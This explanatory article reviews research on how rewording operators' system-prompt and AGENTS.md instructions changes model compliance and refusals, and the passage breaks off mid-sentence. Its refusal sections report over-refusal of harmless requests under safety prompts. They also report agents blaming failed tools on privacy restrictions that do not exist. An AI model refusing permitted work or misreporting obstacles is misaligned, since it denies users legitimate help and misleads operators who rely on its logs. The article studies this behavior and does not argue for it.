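# How rewording an operator's instructions changes a language model's behavior

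## Operator instructions and what counts as the same instruction

Large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, produce text in response to text. Companies use these models to build customer-service assistants, tutors, coding tools and other products. They usually adapt a model to a product by writing instructions in ordinary language, and seldom retrain it. These instructions cover which topics to avoid, what tone to take and what form answers should have. An instruction can have many wordings, and a company's lawyer and its engineer might phrase the same rule differently but expect the same behavior. If the model follows the rule in only one phrasing, the rule is a weaker safeguard than it appears, which matters to anyone who has to vouch for the product.

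### Who writes the instructions, and where they sit

An operator is a company or developer that deploys a model to users. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, uses the word for companies and individuals who access Claude through the API, the interface by which other software calls the model. OpenAI usually says "developer". These terms describe roles, so a programmer who builds an app and then chats with it is the operator while writing its instructions and a user while chatting. A model's provider can also be its operator. Anthropic's *System prompts* page publishes the standing text that the company puts at the start of conversations in its own Claude apps. Changes to that text do not affect products that other companies build through the API.

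A deployment instruction is a standing instruction from the operator that applies to every conversation or session. Most deployment instructions are in the system prompt, a block of text that the operator's software places before the conversation and that the user may never see. Anthropic gives the example of an airline's customer-service assistant with the instruction "Do not discuss current weather conditions even if asked to." A new employee would probably guess that the airline wants to avoid seeming to give authoritative advice on delays. The instruction does not include that reason, a definition of "discuss", or guidance for when a customer asks whether a storm has closed the airport.

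An operator's instructions are subject to the provider's rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command with hard rules that neither developers nor users can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a "prompt stack" made up of the provider's baseline rules, then the developer's instructions, then the user's requests. If a developer rules out content about real public figures and a user asks for an essay on Taylor Swift, a model that gives the developer's rule priority should refuse. The people who write these layers often cannot see each other's text, so an operator who tests a wording is testing it in combination with provider rules that may be partly hidden and may change at short notice.

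Coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands in a software project, usually take their standing instructions from a context file. The best-known format is AGENTS.md, which is used by over 60,000 open-source projects, according to the *AGENTS.md* website. A typical instruction is to use single quotes and no semicolons, or to run the tests before committing a change. Kearns (2026) explains in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* that the format is just Markdown, which is plain text with light formatting marks, and has no mandatory sections or fixed schema. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, has its own equivalent, CLAUDE.md.

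A large project can have several context files. The one nearest to the edited file takes precedence, and an explicit request in the chat overrides them all. In the prompt stack, by contrast, the developer's text outranks the user's. Griffiths (2026), in *Measuring AGENTS.md*, calls the context file guidance: it can include an instruction to leave a file alone but can't enforce it, so a project that needs a guarantee has to use automated checks and access controls.

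### Free text and fixed parameters

System prompts and context files are both free-text customization. The alternative is a fixed parameter, a setting with a short list of values defined by the provider. Google's *Safety settings* page describes one for the Gemini models. The operator can set the filter to off, block few, block some or block most for each of five categories (harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content, and attempts to get around the filters). The filter rates the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. "Block few" blocks only content rated high, while "block most" blocks everything rated low or above. Operators cannot adjust some protections, such as those for child safety.

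A studio that writes dialogue for a violent video game might set its filter for dangerous content to "block few". The setting has fixed values, so the studio's lawyer and engineer cannot word it differently, but they also cannot refine it. Google notes that the filter works on the probability of harm, not its severity. It might therefore rate "The robot punched me" as more likely to be unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though many people would find the second more severe. An operator who cares about severity would have to write an instruction about it, because no setting covers it.

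The same product can also use both kinds of control. OpenAI offers a verbosity setting with the values low, medium and high, and its *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* advises developers to keep their prompts stable and use this setting instead of rewriting them. The setting influences how detailed an answer is but imposes no hard limit, and OpenAI tells developers who need a minimum length to ask for it in the prompt, which is free text. A fixed parameter therefore removes the variation that comes from wording, but the output can still vary.

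### When two wordings are the same instruction

Two instructions can share a topic and a purpose but require different things, so "same intent" is too loose a standard for an experiment. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) needed matching versions of a safety policy for an automated judge, so in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* they compared wordings on six points. Three annotators independently marked each point as preserved, weakened or broken. A pair of wordings counted as equivalent only if all three marked all six points as preserved.

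The table applies the six points to Weng and colleagues' example clause, "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization." The changes in the last column are made up for illustration.

| Point | What the annotator checks | A change that spoils the match |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Does the rule bind as strongly (must, should, may)? | "should avoid sharing private information" |
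| Scope | Does it cover the same behavior? | "must not share payment details" |
| Exceptions | Do the same exceptions apply, with the same triggers? | "without verified authorization or a court order" |
| Burden of proof | Does the same party have to justify itself? | "if the person concerned has shown grounds to object" |
| Default rule | Is the outcome the same when the facts are uncertain? | "If the authorization is unclear, share." |
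| Implied threshold | How serious must an act be to count as a violation? | "where sharing would cause significant harm" |

The points overlap a little. Moving the burden of proof usually moves the default too, since whoever has to prove something loses if they can't. The points also suit safety policies better than house style. For "single quotes, no semicolons", the burden of proof hardly arises, and whether two wordings give the same instruction depends almost entirely on force, scope and exceptions.

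An equivalent rewording passes all six. A clear example is replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from", which is more formal but forbids the same acts just as strongly. Switching between active and passive voice or changing the order can also pass.

A near-equivalent rewording keeps the topic and the apparent aim but changes one element of meaning, as when "must not" becomes "should avoid". The agent still has a rule against sharing, and in an ordinary case it would act the same way under either version, but "should avoid" allows sharing when there is a good reason. Neumann and colleagues likewise note that "must" and "should" signal different degrees of obligation.

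Some pairs look like rewordings but are different instructions. If an expenses assistant's instructions change from "the policy requires a receipt" to "the policy recommends a receipt", paying a claim without a receipt breaks the original rule but complies with the new one. A rough test for this grade is whether conduct that violates one version can satisfy the other without an excuse. A change to "should avoid" does not meet this test, because a departure from it still calls for a reason. The distinction is thin, since both changes weaken the rule, and a strict reader could group them together. For reading evidence, it matters more that neither new wording is equivalent to the original. If behavior changes after either one, the model may have correctly followed the new instruction.

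Even the top grade involves judgment. Weng and colleagues illustrate a change of vocabulary with "The agent is prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent." A privacy lawyer might object that consent differs from authorization, since a manager can authorize a disclosure to which the customer never consented. Their example of "should avoid" weakens the instruction's force, but it also lowers the standard of proof by replacing "verified authorization" with a "reasonable indication" of it.

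It is harder still to judge whether reordering a policy changes the instruction. Weng and colleagues count a version that moves the exception to the front as equivalent because, they argue, order in a policy does not imply priority, though they concede that the move may make an obligation more salient. They do not count a policy as equivalent if it is rewritten to describe safe conduct instead of unsafe conduct. When the evidence is borderline, that rewrite can alter which verdict the policy favors, so it changes the default rule.

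### What a fair test needs

An assistant may behave differently after an operator rewrites a rule because the new wording changed the rule's meaning, because the assistant's behavior varies even when the wording stays the same, or because the new wording includes an odd phrase whose effect doesn't generalize to other rewordings. A fair test has to account for all three possibilities.

Because rewording an instruction can change its meaning, people should check that the versions match, without regard to how the model behaved. Researchers often have a language model write the alternative versions, as Weng and colleagues did, and a generated paraphrase can drop an exception without looking wrong. Their automatic check covers length, whether the text has changed, and whether certain keywords are present, so it would not catch a lost exception. Human annotators therefore check the versions too,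 giving six ratings before an overall opinion so that their general impression does not affect the individual ratings.

The assistant that might have behaved differently anyway is a matter of rerun noise, the variation in output when exactly the same prompt is run again. A language model normally picks each next word with some randomness. Developers can turn this down with a setting called temperature, but even at temperature zero identical prompts do not always give identical results, so the noise has to be measured. The method is simple. Run the identical prompt several times on each case and compare the runs in pairs. Three runs make three pairs, and if two runs return "safe" and one returns "unsafe", two of the three pairs disagree. The average over all cases is the disagreement to expect from rerunning alone, and Weng and colleagues subtract it:

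excess flips = (rate at which wording A and wording B disagree) − (rate at which two runs of wording A disagree)

If verdicts differ between the wordings in 12 of 100 cases, and between reruns in 8 of 100, the wording accounts for 4 of those 12.

Subtracting the disagreement between runs of the same wording from the disagreement between wordings can hide a change in compliance. For example, a model might follow an instruction in 70% of runs under wording A and 80% under wording B. If the runs are independent, a run of A and a run of B disagree 38% of the time (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), while two runs of A disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The excess is minus 4 points, although compliance rose by 10 points. A count of flips is therefore best read next to each wording's compliance rate, the share of runs in which the model did what the instruction required.

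Comparisons based on a small number of runs can also be misleading. If a model follows two wordings equally often, in 80% of runs, and a tester tries each wording ten times, the standard deviation of the gap between the two observed rates is about 18 percentage points. With a hundred runs each, it is still about 6. Griffiths ran into this problem in a related experiment that compared a coding agent with and without a context file. One run of each gave a clear result, but the median of five runs showed the opposite.

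Testing several wordings is useful because an occasional phrase has an unusual effect. If testers try only two, and one reaches 90% compliance and the other 60%, they can't tell whether the first is unusually good, the second is unusually bad, or a gap of that size is normal. Testers also learn little from two wordings that agree. With ten or twenty, they can see the typical rate and the worst one, which is what an operator most needs to know. The wording variance is the variance left after subtracting the noise between reruns of the same wording. When each wording gets *n* runs, the variance of the observed compliance rates is, on average, the wording variance plus the mean of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is a wording's true compliance rate. The second term is the noise, which shrinks as *n* grows. Varying one feature at a time, such as syntax, vocabulary, or the position of an exception,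 helps testers identify the source of a large spread.

### The operator's words and the user's words

Many experiments on wording reword the user's request and keep the operator's text the same, so they don't test the effect of rewording the operator's instructions. In the airline's case, such an experiment might keep the rule as it is and have one customer ask "Is it snowing in Oslo?" and another ask whether to expect snow at Oslo airport. An experiment on the operator's wording might instead replace the rule with "Current weather is off limits, even if a customer asks."

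An operator can try a dozen versions of its system prompt before launch and keep using the one that works best, but it can only sample the ways its customers phrase their questions. A phrase that happens to work badly in the system prompt is present in every conversation, whereas a badly phrased question affects only one. The system prompt and the user's messages also differ in authority, because providers train models to give some sources of instruction priority over others. A model that behaves consistently when users rephrase their questions may still be sensitive to the wording of an operator's standing rule, or the reverse, so results from rewording users' questions are indirect evidence about operators' instructions.

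Checking that two versions match is also different for user questions than for operator instructions. A question about snow has no exceptions or burden of proof to preserve, so the two versions only need to ask for the same thing. Users also tend to add information when they rephrase. "I'm a pilot, is it snowing in Oslo?" is a new request, so a different answer to it would not show sensitivity to wording.

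Some text is hard to classify as an operator instruction or a user request. A developer working alone may write both the context file and the requests to the agent. Users can save style preferences that persist like an operator's instructions but have the lowest priority. Some operators also run automated pipelines with no human user, such as a model that applies a written policy to transcripts. Most of these cases can be classified by the text's function: a standing rule from whoever deploys the model is an operator instruction, and a request for a particular piece of work is a user request.

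## One coding rule written in four styles

Context files suit controlled tests of wording because a researcher can change one sentence in a real project's file, leave the rest alone, and check with a script whether the agent followed it. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested a single rule this way. The agent must put the comment "# @tracked" directly below the opening line of any Python function it adds or changes. Python ignores comments, so the marker does not affect whether the code works.

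Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues read 50 sections on coding conventions in open-source projects' AGENTS.md files and found five writing styles (*Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software*, 2025). Some sections described the project ("This project uses the Linux Kernel Style Guideline"), some gave direct commands, some forbade things, some added a reason, and some attached a condition. Tsuchida and colleagues left out description, because it gives no explicit instruction, and wrote the rule once in each of the other four styles.

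| Style | Text, shortened |
|---|---|
| Direct | Add the comment to "every Python function you add or modify" |
| With a reason | The direct text, plus the explanation that a code-audit system relies on the marker to find functions an agent has touched |
| Conditional | "If you add or modify a Python function, add the comment" |
| Prohibition | "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment" |

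All four texts specify the same place for the comment. One also gives a reason, which adds 11 words. The other three have about 20 words each.

The researchers added one text at a time as the last line of the context file in 86 programming tasks. The tasks come from 10 open-source projects and belong to the benchmark introduced in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. Within a task, every version of the rule had the same position and surrounding text. They ran each version three times on four combinations of a model and a harness, the software that passes the model its instructions and lets it edit files. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 ran in Claude Code. Two open-weight models, which anyone can download, ran in Qwen Code.

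That makes 4,128 sessions. The researchers excluded the roughly 7% that touched no Python function. A session passed only if every function the agent added or changed had the comment.

### What held across models and what did not

The table shows the share of sessions that passed. The p-value comes from a Friedman test, which ranks the four styles within each task. The p-value is the probability of rankings at least this uneven if style made no difference.

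| Model (harness) | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibition | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% | < 0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Claude Code) | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% | < 0.001 |
| gpt-oss-120b (Qwen Code) | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% | < 0.001 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next (Qwen Code) | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.343 |

In the three combinations where style made a significant difference, agents followed the conditional text less often than either the direct text or the text with a reason. On Opus 5 the difference was 13 to 14 points. If the roughly 250 sessions behind each figure were independent, the difference between two styles would have a standard error of about 4 points from rerun noise, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The gpt-oss-120b result is also significant, but it is based on few successes, about 17 sessions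 at 6.7% and about two at 0.8%. Qwen3-Coder-Next almost never followed the rule, so its results are not useful for comparing styles.

The prohibition also did badly. It scored below the direct text and the text with a reason in every combination, although those gaps were not significant on Opus 5. Sonnet 5 followed the prohibition half as often as the conditional text, and did not follow it more often than the direct text in any task. Tsuchida and colleagues advise developers to avoid conditional phrasing, but these results give developers who use Sonnet 5 even more reason to avoid "never … without".

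No single style was best on every model. Adding a reason to the direct text made almost no difference on Opus 5, lowered compliance by 22 points on Sonnet 5, and tripled it on gpt-oss-120b. When a project's developers share one context file but use different agents, wording tuned on one agent may do worse on another.

Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 ran in the same version of Claude Code, so the difference in their sensitivity (a spread of 14 points for Opus 5 and 54 for Sonnet 5) comes from the models. Sonnet 5 is the less capable of the two, but one pair of models can't show that sensitivity falls as capability rises. The open-weight models ran only in Qwen Code, so their low rates could come from the models or from the harness. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of the instructions built into coding agents, found that Qwen Code puts some of its instructions and background facts into messages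 labeled as the user's, and sometimes inserts a reply the model never wrote, "Got it. Thanks for the context!" The same rule may therefore reach a model in a different form, and perhaps with different authority, in each harness.

Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that agents overlook the conditional text more easily because they must first judge whether their own action meets the condition. This is plausible but incomplete, because the direct text also requires the agent to work out which functions it has touched. The direct text differs mainly in putting the command first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that order from the effect of the word "if".

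*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) offers older evidence of the same effect. It tested 15 models on long instructions from real agent products, and every model met conditional requirements less often than plainly stated ones, by 13 to 24 percentage points. GPT-4o, for example, met 35.1% of the conditional requirements and 58.0% of the plain ones. But the conditional requirements may have been harder, since they weren't reworded versions of the plain ones.

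### Whether the four texts require the same thing

The conditional text uses "a Python function" where the direct text uses "every". If an agent changes three functions and marks only one, it has clearly broken the direct rule, but it is unclear whether it has broken the conditional one.

Linguists have long studied sentences of this kind. Both answers are possible in English, and context decides which one makes sense. Champollion, Bumford and Henderson compare two endings to "if a man has a garage with a window". If the man keeps "it" open while he is away, one open window is enough, but if he keeps "it" closed, the natural meaning is that he closes them all. Brasoveanu contrasts people who have a dime and put it in the parking meter with the classic farmer who owns a donkey and beats it. Nobody expects the people to put in all their dimes, but the farmer sentence covers every donkey he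 owns.

For a marker that belongs to a particular function, the "every" reading is much more natural. The text also places the comment below "its" opening line, which ties each comment to its own function. Most programmers would take the conditional text and the direct text as the same instruction, which would make the change an equivalent rewording. But only "every" excludes the weaker reading, and the scoring penalizes an agent that acts on that reading. Both readings require the same thing when the agent touches exactly one function, so results from those sessions would settle how much the ambiguity matters. Tsuchida and colleagues do not report them separately.

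The prohibition, "Never modify a function without the comment," is ambiguous in a different way. It can mean that the agent must add the comment when it modifies a function, or that functions lacking the comment are off limits, just as "never enter a room without a fire exit" rules out rooms that lack one. The second reading makes little sense in a project where hardly any functions have the comment yet, but a model that considered it would have no clear instruction to add one.

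The text with a reason keeps the rule's force, scope and exceptions but adds information, so it tests the effect of an explanation more than the effect of a rewording. Tsuchida and colleagues report no independent check that the four texts match, whereas Weng and colleagues had annotators check their safety policies point by point. The comparison of the direct and conditional texts is the cleanest in the study, and it shows a loss on an ordinary reading of the words.

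### How far the result extends

The study tested only one text per style, so a gap may come from a particular sentence rather than the style. Tsuchida and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that the conditional text did worse than both the direct text and the text with a reason in all three combinations with a significant effect. This shows that several models handled this sentence badly, but not that they would do the same with other conditional wordings, such as "When you edit a function, mark it" or "Should you change a function, add the comment". The 86 tasks also share 10 codebases and context files, so they aren't fully independent, and the true p-values are probably larger than the reported ones.

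The condition in the test is also unusual because it was always satisfied, since every session in the analysis touched at least one Python function. Many conditional rules in real context files have a condition that usually isn't met. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues quote one: "If you need to use reflection, use ReflectionUtils APIs." A developer could rewrite it as "Use ReflectionUtils APIs for all reflection", but the agent would still have to recognize when the rule applies. The experiment supports removing an "if" that is always satisfied, but it is weaker evidence about conditions that a rule needs.

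*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of open-source projects, found at least one rule in 98.2% of instruction sets, most often about code conventions. The "# @tracked" marker is also a code convention, but it is arbitrary, and an agent would never add it unprompted. Most conventions match the code that the agent sees around it.

The marker rule also requires an extra step, even when it is worded as a prohibition. Rewording may have a different effect on rules that require an agent to hold back. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested agents on projects with policies on AI-written contributions. Where the policy required the agent to refuse, all four agents went ahead anyway, and quoting the prohibition word for word left refusal at 0% for three of them. Quoting the rule did help with disclosing the use of AI, which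 adds a step. Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rate rose from 37% to 77%.

Wording may also matter less for many real rules. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked 2,053 instructions from real context files against the code changes that agents then made. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions every time, 37.3% never, and only 8.3% some of the time. These figures are rough because half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant changes to check, and a manual review found that about three in ten of the checking scripts did not test the instruction correctly. Still, the split remained among instructions with at least five relevant changes. Rewording can probably change compliance more easily for a rule that Claude follows in 17% to 78% of sessions than for one that agents always follow. But Voria and colleagues did not reword any instructions, so some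 that agents never followed might have worked with different wording.

### Changing the file around the rule

Tsuchida and colleagues took the marker from McMillan's *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), which kept the rule's wording fixed and changed the file around it. McMillan ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions on two codebases in TypeScript, another programming language. The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one codebase, with five tasks and 50 sessions per condition. Without a context file, the agent never produced the marker, so any compliance was a response to the instruction.

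McMillan varied four features, mostly one at a time, and counted the share of functions that carried the comment.

| What changed | Versions | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Line 2, 63, 128, 187 and 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | One main file; with AGENTS.md added; with two more files in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
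| A contradicting rule in a second file | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. That doesn't show that a feature has no effect, so McMillan also computed Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect. The data favored no effect by about 10 to 1 for length and about 19 to 1 for the contradicting rule. The second result is surprising because the contradicting rule told the agent not to put comments inside functions unless they were documentation. For position and the number of files, the data ruled out effects above about 6 points but not smaller ones.

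Together, the two studies suggest that a rule's wording matters more than its position in the file, but the comparison is imperfect because they used different models, programming languages and scoring methods. McMillan counted functions, while Tsuchida and colleagues failed a whole session for one missing comment. In McMillan's main set of sessions, Sonnet 4.6 marked about 63% of functions, but only 34% of sessions had no omission. All-or-nothing scoring can also enlarge a gap between wordings. If an agent marks each of ten functions independently, a drop in its marking rate from 97% to 90% cuts the share of perfect sessions from 74% to 35%.

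McMillan found that compliance varied more with the work than with the wording of the rule. It ranged from 84.4% when the agent built a button to 45.1% when it reworked a sidebar, which involved 17 or 18 functions on average. The odds of compliance also fell by about 5.6% with each additional function in a session, although McMillan noticed this pattern only during the analysis, and its shape varied by task. An operator who compares two wordings on short, simple jobs could therefore overestimate compliance with both.

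McMillan used only one phrasing, which said "MUST" and gave the code audit as the reason. Either the verb or the reason could have affected compliance. Giving the reason changed compliance in opposite directions for Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b, and *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that the strength of the obligation verb matters greatly for some models and hardly at all for others.

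## Refusals under reworded instructions

Operators also write instructions about when a model should decline a request. A model can err by helping with something harmful or by refusing a harmless request, which researchers call over-refusal. A wording that reduces one error often increases the other, and a single refusal rate may not show when the increase outweighs the reduction.

Most experiments that change an operator's text about refusals also change its meaning. They show how much an instruction can affect a model's refusals, but not how much of that effect comes from the wording. Experiments that reword users' requests come closer to holding the meaning fixed, but they don't test the operator's instructions.

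### Prompts that put safety first

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 72 system prompts on 13 models and kept the users' requests the same. Each prompt stressed one of eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. The models refused 20.8% of requests under the prompts that stressed refusal and 15.5% under the others. Both rates are probably low because three-quarters of the test items came from a benchmark of whether models prioritize the right instructions, not from one on harmful requests.

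A higher refusal rate could mean that a model has become better at spotting unsafe requests or just more cautious. To separate the two, Gupta and Tanwisuth used signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests the model refuses and *F* the share of safe requests it refuses. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve.

discriminability: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

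criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d′* means the model separates safe from unsafe requests better, and a lower *c* means it refuses more readily. The average *c* was 0.553 under the prompts that stressed answering and 0.302 under those that stressed refusal, and it was lower under the refusal prompts in all 13 models. The change in *d′* was smaller and less consistent. At a *d′* of 2.4, which is close to the study's averages, that change in *c* would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe requests from about 4% to 7%.

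*PsychoSafe* (2026) fits the same pattern. A safety-oriented system prompt raised one model's refusals of unsafe requests from 59.0% to 78.5%, but over-refusal also rose, from 13.2% to 24.0%. By the formulas above, *d′* rose only from about 1.3 to 1.5, while *c* fell from about 0.4 to zero. Zheng and colleagues reported in 2024 that safety prompts made models more likely to refuse harmless requests too. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) found that prompts emphasizing safety made over-refusal worse.

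Gupta and Tanwisuth also wrote each priority at three levels of detail. The refusal rate was 14.5% for vague prompts, 16.5% for explicit ones, and 17.4% for explicit ones with a default for uncertain cases. Discriminability did not reliably improve with more detail. The vague and explicit prompts are not equivalent by the six points that Weng and colleagues use for safety judges' policies. "Be safety-first when responding" leaves the model to decide what that covers, whereas the explicit prompts name kinds of request to refuse.

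The study used three versions of each priority at each level of detail, but Gupta and Tanwisuth pooled them and do not report how much refusals varied between versions. The versions are also only loosely equivalent. One alternative to "Be safety-first when responding" is "Prioritize preventing harm over completing the task", which adds a rule for when safety conflicts with the task.

The results rest mainly on smaller open-weight models. For the analysis of safe and unsafe requests, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered only 28 to 30 requests. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, labeled the responses. One human rater agreed with the final labels on 68.6% of 105 responses, but on 18 of the 21 that the rater identified as refusals.

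Safety language can also produce refusals that no rule calls for. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) examined agents whose tools failed to return data. When the system prompt included an instruction to "always prioritize user privacy and data security", all four models more often attributed the failure to a nonexistent privacy restriction. An operator who read the logs might think the privacy instruction was working.

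### The same prompts on different models

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compared how often five models refused requests about protein design under different system prompts. Each model received the same 36 requests five times with each prompt. A third of the requests were harmless, and the rest were about dangerous pathogens or toxins. The table shows the share of requests refused.

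| Model | Neutral prompt | No system prompt | Researcher persona | User described as a credentialed researcher | Told to refuse when in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.2% | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 80.6% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 80.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.0% | 15.0% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 31.1% |
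| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.7% |

These prompts ask for different things, so the differences within a row don't measure the effect of wording. The last column still shows operators that the same instruction can affect models very differently. The instruction to refuse when in doubt made Nova Pro refuse most requests, but it made Mistral Large 3 refuse only about a third.

The two Claude models refused every request about a pathogen or toxin under every prompt, so their refusal rates could change only on the 12 harmless requests. This kept their overall ranges small, at 5.6 and 6.7 points across the four alternative prompts. Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7% of the harmless requests under the neutral prompt but 61.7% when the prompt described the user as a credentialed researcher, which an operator would probably do to reduce over-refusal.

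Anthropic's API marked most of the Claude refusals as filtered content, and Weidener and colleagues infer that a filter outside the model made these decisions. If so, refusals may have stayed stable partly because the operator's wording has little effect on the filter. But Sonnet's refusals of harmless requests did change with the system prompt, so either the prompt has some effect on the filter or the model itself caused that change.

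A scoring choice reversed one of the results. When the researchers counted responses labeled "non-responsive" as refusals, DeepSeek R1 appeared to refuse less when told to refuse (77.2%) than with no system prompt (93.3%). They then found that one of the judge models had put this label on long, substantive answers. Without those labels, the model refused 31.1% of the time when told to refuse and 15.0% with no system prompt.

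### A short prompt, principles and rules

Another comparison, posted online without peer review, is closer to a choice that operators face because all its prompts had the same general aim. One system prompt had a few sentences about being helpful, honest and harmless, another listed eight principles, and a third had 30 lines of rules. The main test used two models with 8 billion parameters each (a measure of size). One was a DeepSeek model with little safety training, and the other had received extra safety training.

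The three texts were not equivalent. For example, the rules named specific topics to refuse, while the principles mostly left the model to decide what would cause harm. The experiment also included combinations of the texts and a condition with no system prompt. Each run had 500 questions, of which 400 came from OR-Bench, a collection of harmful requests and harmless ones that look risky. The other 100 tested general knowledge.

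With a suitable prompt, the DeepSeek model came within about 5% of the safety-trained model's refusal rate on harmful requests. The safety-trained model refused 98% to 100% of the hardest harmless requests, roughly twice the DeepSeek model's rate. The shortest prompt made the DeepSeek model refuse noticeably more harmless requests, but it did not do this to GPT-4o. On the hardest harmless requests, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused least when given principles, while Gemini 2.5 Flash refused least when given rules.

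This evidence is too thin to rank the styles. The hardest harmless set had only 50 requests per run, so at a true refusal rate of 50%, chance alone would give the measured rate a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The author ran the test three times but drew new requests each time, so the variation between runs mixes rerun noise with differences between requests. The two small models also started from different base models, so safety training is not the only difference between them. The best style did depend on the model, as in Tsuchida and colleagues' results on coding rules.

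### Instructions to always answer

Some operators tell a model to always give an answer so that customers don't get refusals. In *The Compliance Trap*, Kumar (2026) tested a strong instruction of this kind on 11 models. Most of the study's 67,221 scored responses come from an experiment on threats to shut down or replace the model. The direct test of the instruction uses 19,206 responses, half with it and half without.

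Most refusals in this study are admissions that the model doesn't know the answer, not safety decisions. Some tasks had multiple-choice questions, including some that could not be answered from the information given. For these tasks, Kumar added a line telling the model to choose a letter and "not refuse to answer or claim insufficient information." In other tasks, a good response would question an ambiguous request, and Kumar told the model not to ask for clarification. Where a good response would find a mistake in a draft solution, Kumar told the model that the solution was correct.

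Accuracy across all tasks fell from 84.4% to 57.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 78.1% to 62.3% for GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6's drop from 84.5% to 82.4% was not significant. Kumar counts eight models with significant drops, but one of them, Gemma 3 27B, would not pass the stricter threshold Kumar applies to the main results.

The largest change in actual refusals was in DeepSeek V4 Pro, which correctly declined 100% of the unanswerable questions at baseline but only 15.7% with both the added line and a threat. The added line can't account for all of that drop. The model's accuracy across all tasks fell by 9.3 points with the line alone and by 30.2 points with both.

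Kumar treats choosing a letter as a failure of the model, but the instruction also demanded it. Kumar compared prompts with and without the instruction, so the two conditions were not equivalent. Kumar argues that similar instructions are common in deployed products and gives "always provide an answer" as an example. That wording is milder, because a model could comply by saying that the passage doesn't settle the question. Kumar did not test milder versions, and placed the instruction after the task, not in the system prompt.

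The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, who published the data and code. At least one figure needs correcting. Kumar reports a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵ for V4 Pro's drop with the line alone, but applying the stated test to the stated rates gives about 7 × 10⁻⁶. The test also treats three runs of the same task as independent. These problems don't cast doubt on the larger drops. The study is decent evidence that forbidding models to admit ignorance makes many of them guess, but it provides no evidence on how much the phrasing matters.

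*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) varied how firmly a prompt demanded an answer. When judging whether text was offensive, models tended to refuse more if the prompt did not insist on an answer. Without that insistence, Llama 2 13B refused 74.29% of the time and Gemma 2 9B 39.65%. When the task was to judge how the meaning of one sentence relates to another, the prompts made little or no difference. The firmness of the demand may therefore matter mainly when the material looks sensitive.

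### Rewording the user's request

Experiments that reword users' requests measure how consistently a model applies one policy, so they are only indirect evidence about rewording the policy itself. They do suggest that a small change in text can change whether a model refuses a borderline request, so operators have reason to test their own wording on such requests.

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built a set of about 10,000 prompts called ParaGuard to measure this consistency. They took 2,000 requests from collections of harmless prompts that look risky and generated five rewordings of each. Software checked that each rewording was close enough in meaning to the original, but not almost identical to it, and had a middling safety score. The paper describes no human check, and the threshold for similarity of meaning was fairly loose (0.60,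 where identical texts score 1), so some rewordings may have changed the request.

A made-up example shows why consistency needs its own measure. Two models each receive five harmless requests in four wordings, which makes 20 prompts. The table shows how many wordings each model refuses.

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 | Request 5 | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
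| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 20% |

Model A makes the wrong decision on one request, whichever wording is used. Model B's decision changes with the wording on four requests. Each of the five requests has six pairs of wordings, for a total of 30 pairs. Model A's decisions never differ within a pair, while model B's differ in 12 of the 30. An operator could fix model A by dealing with one topic, but model B's refusals would be harder to predict.

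ParaGuard's measures are more elaborate than a count of contradictions. For each refused prompt, the software finds the five most similar accepted prompts and gives each pair a score:

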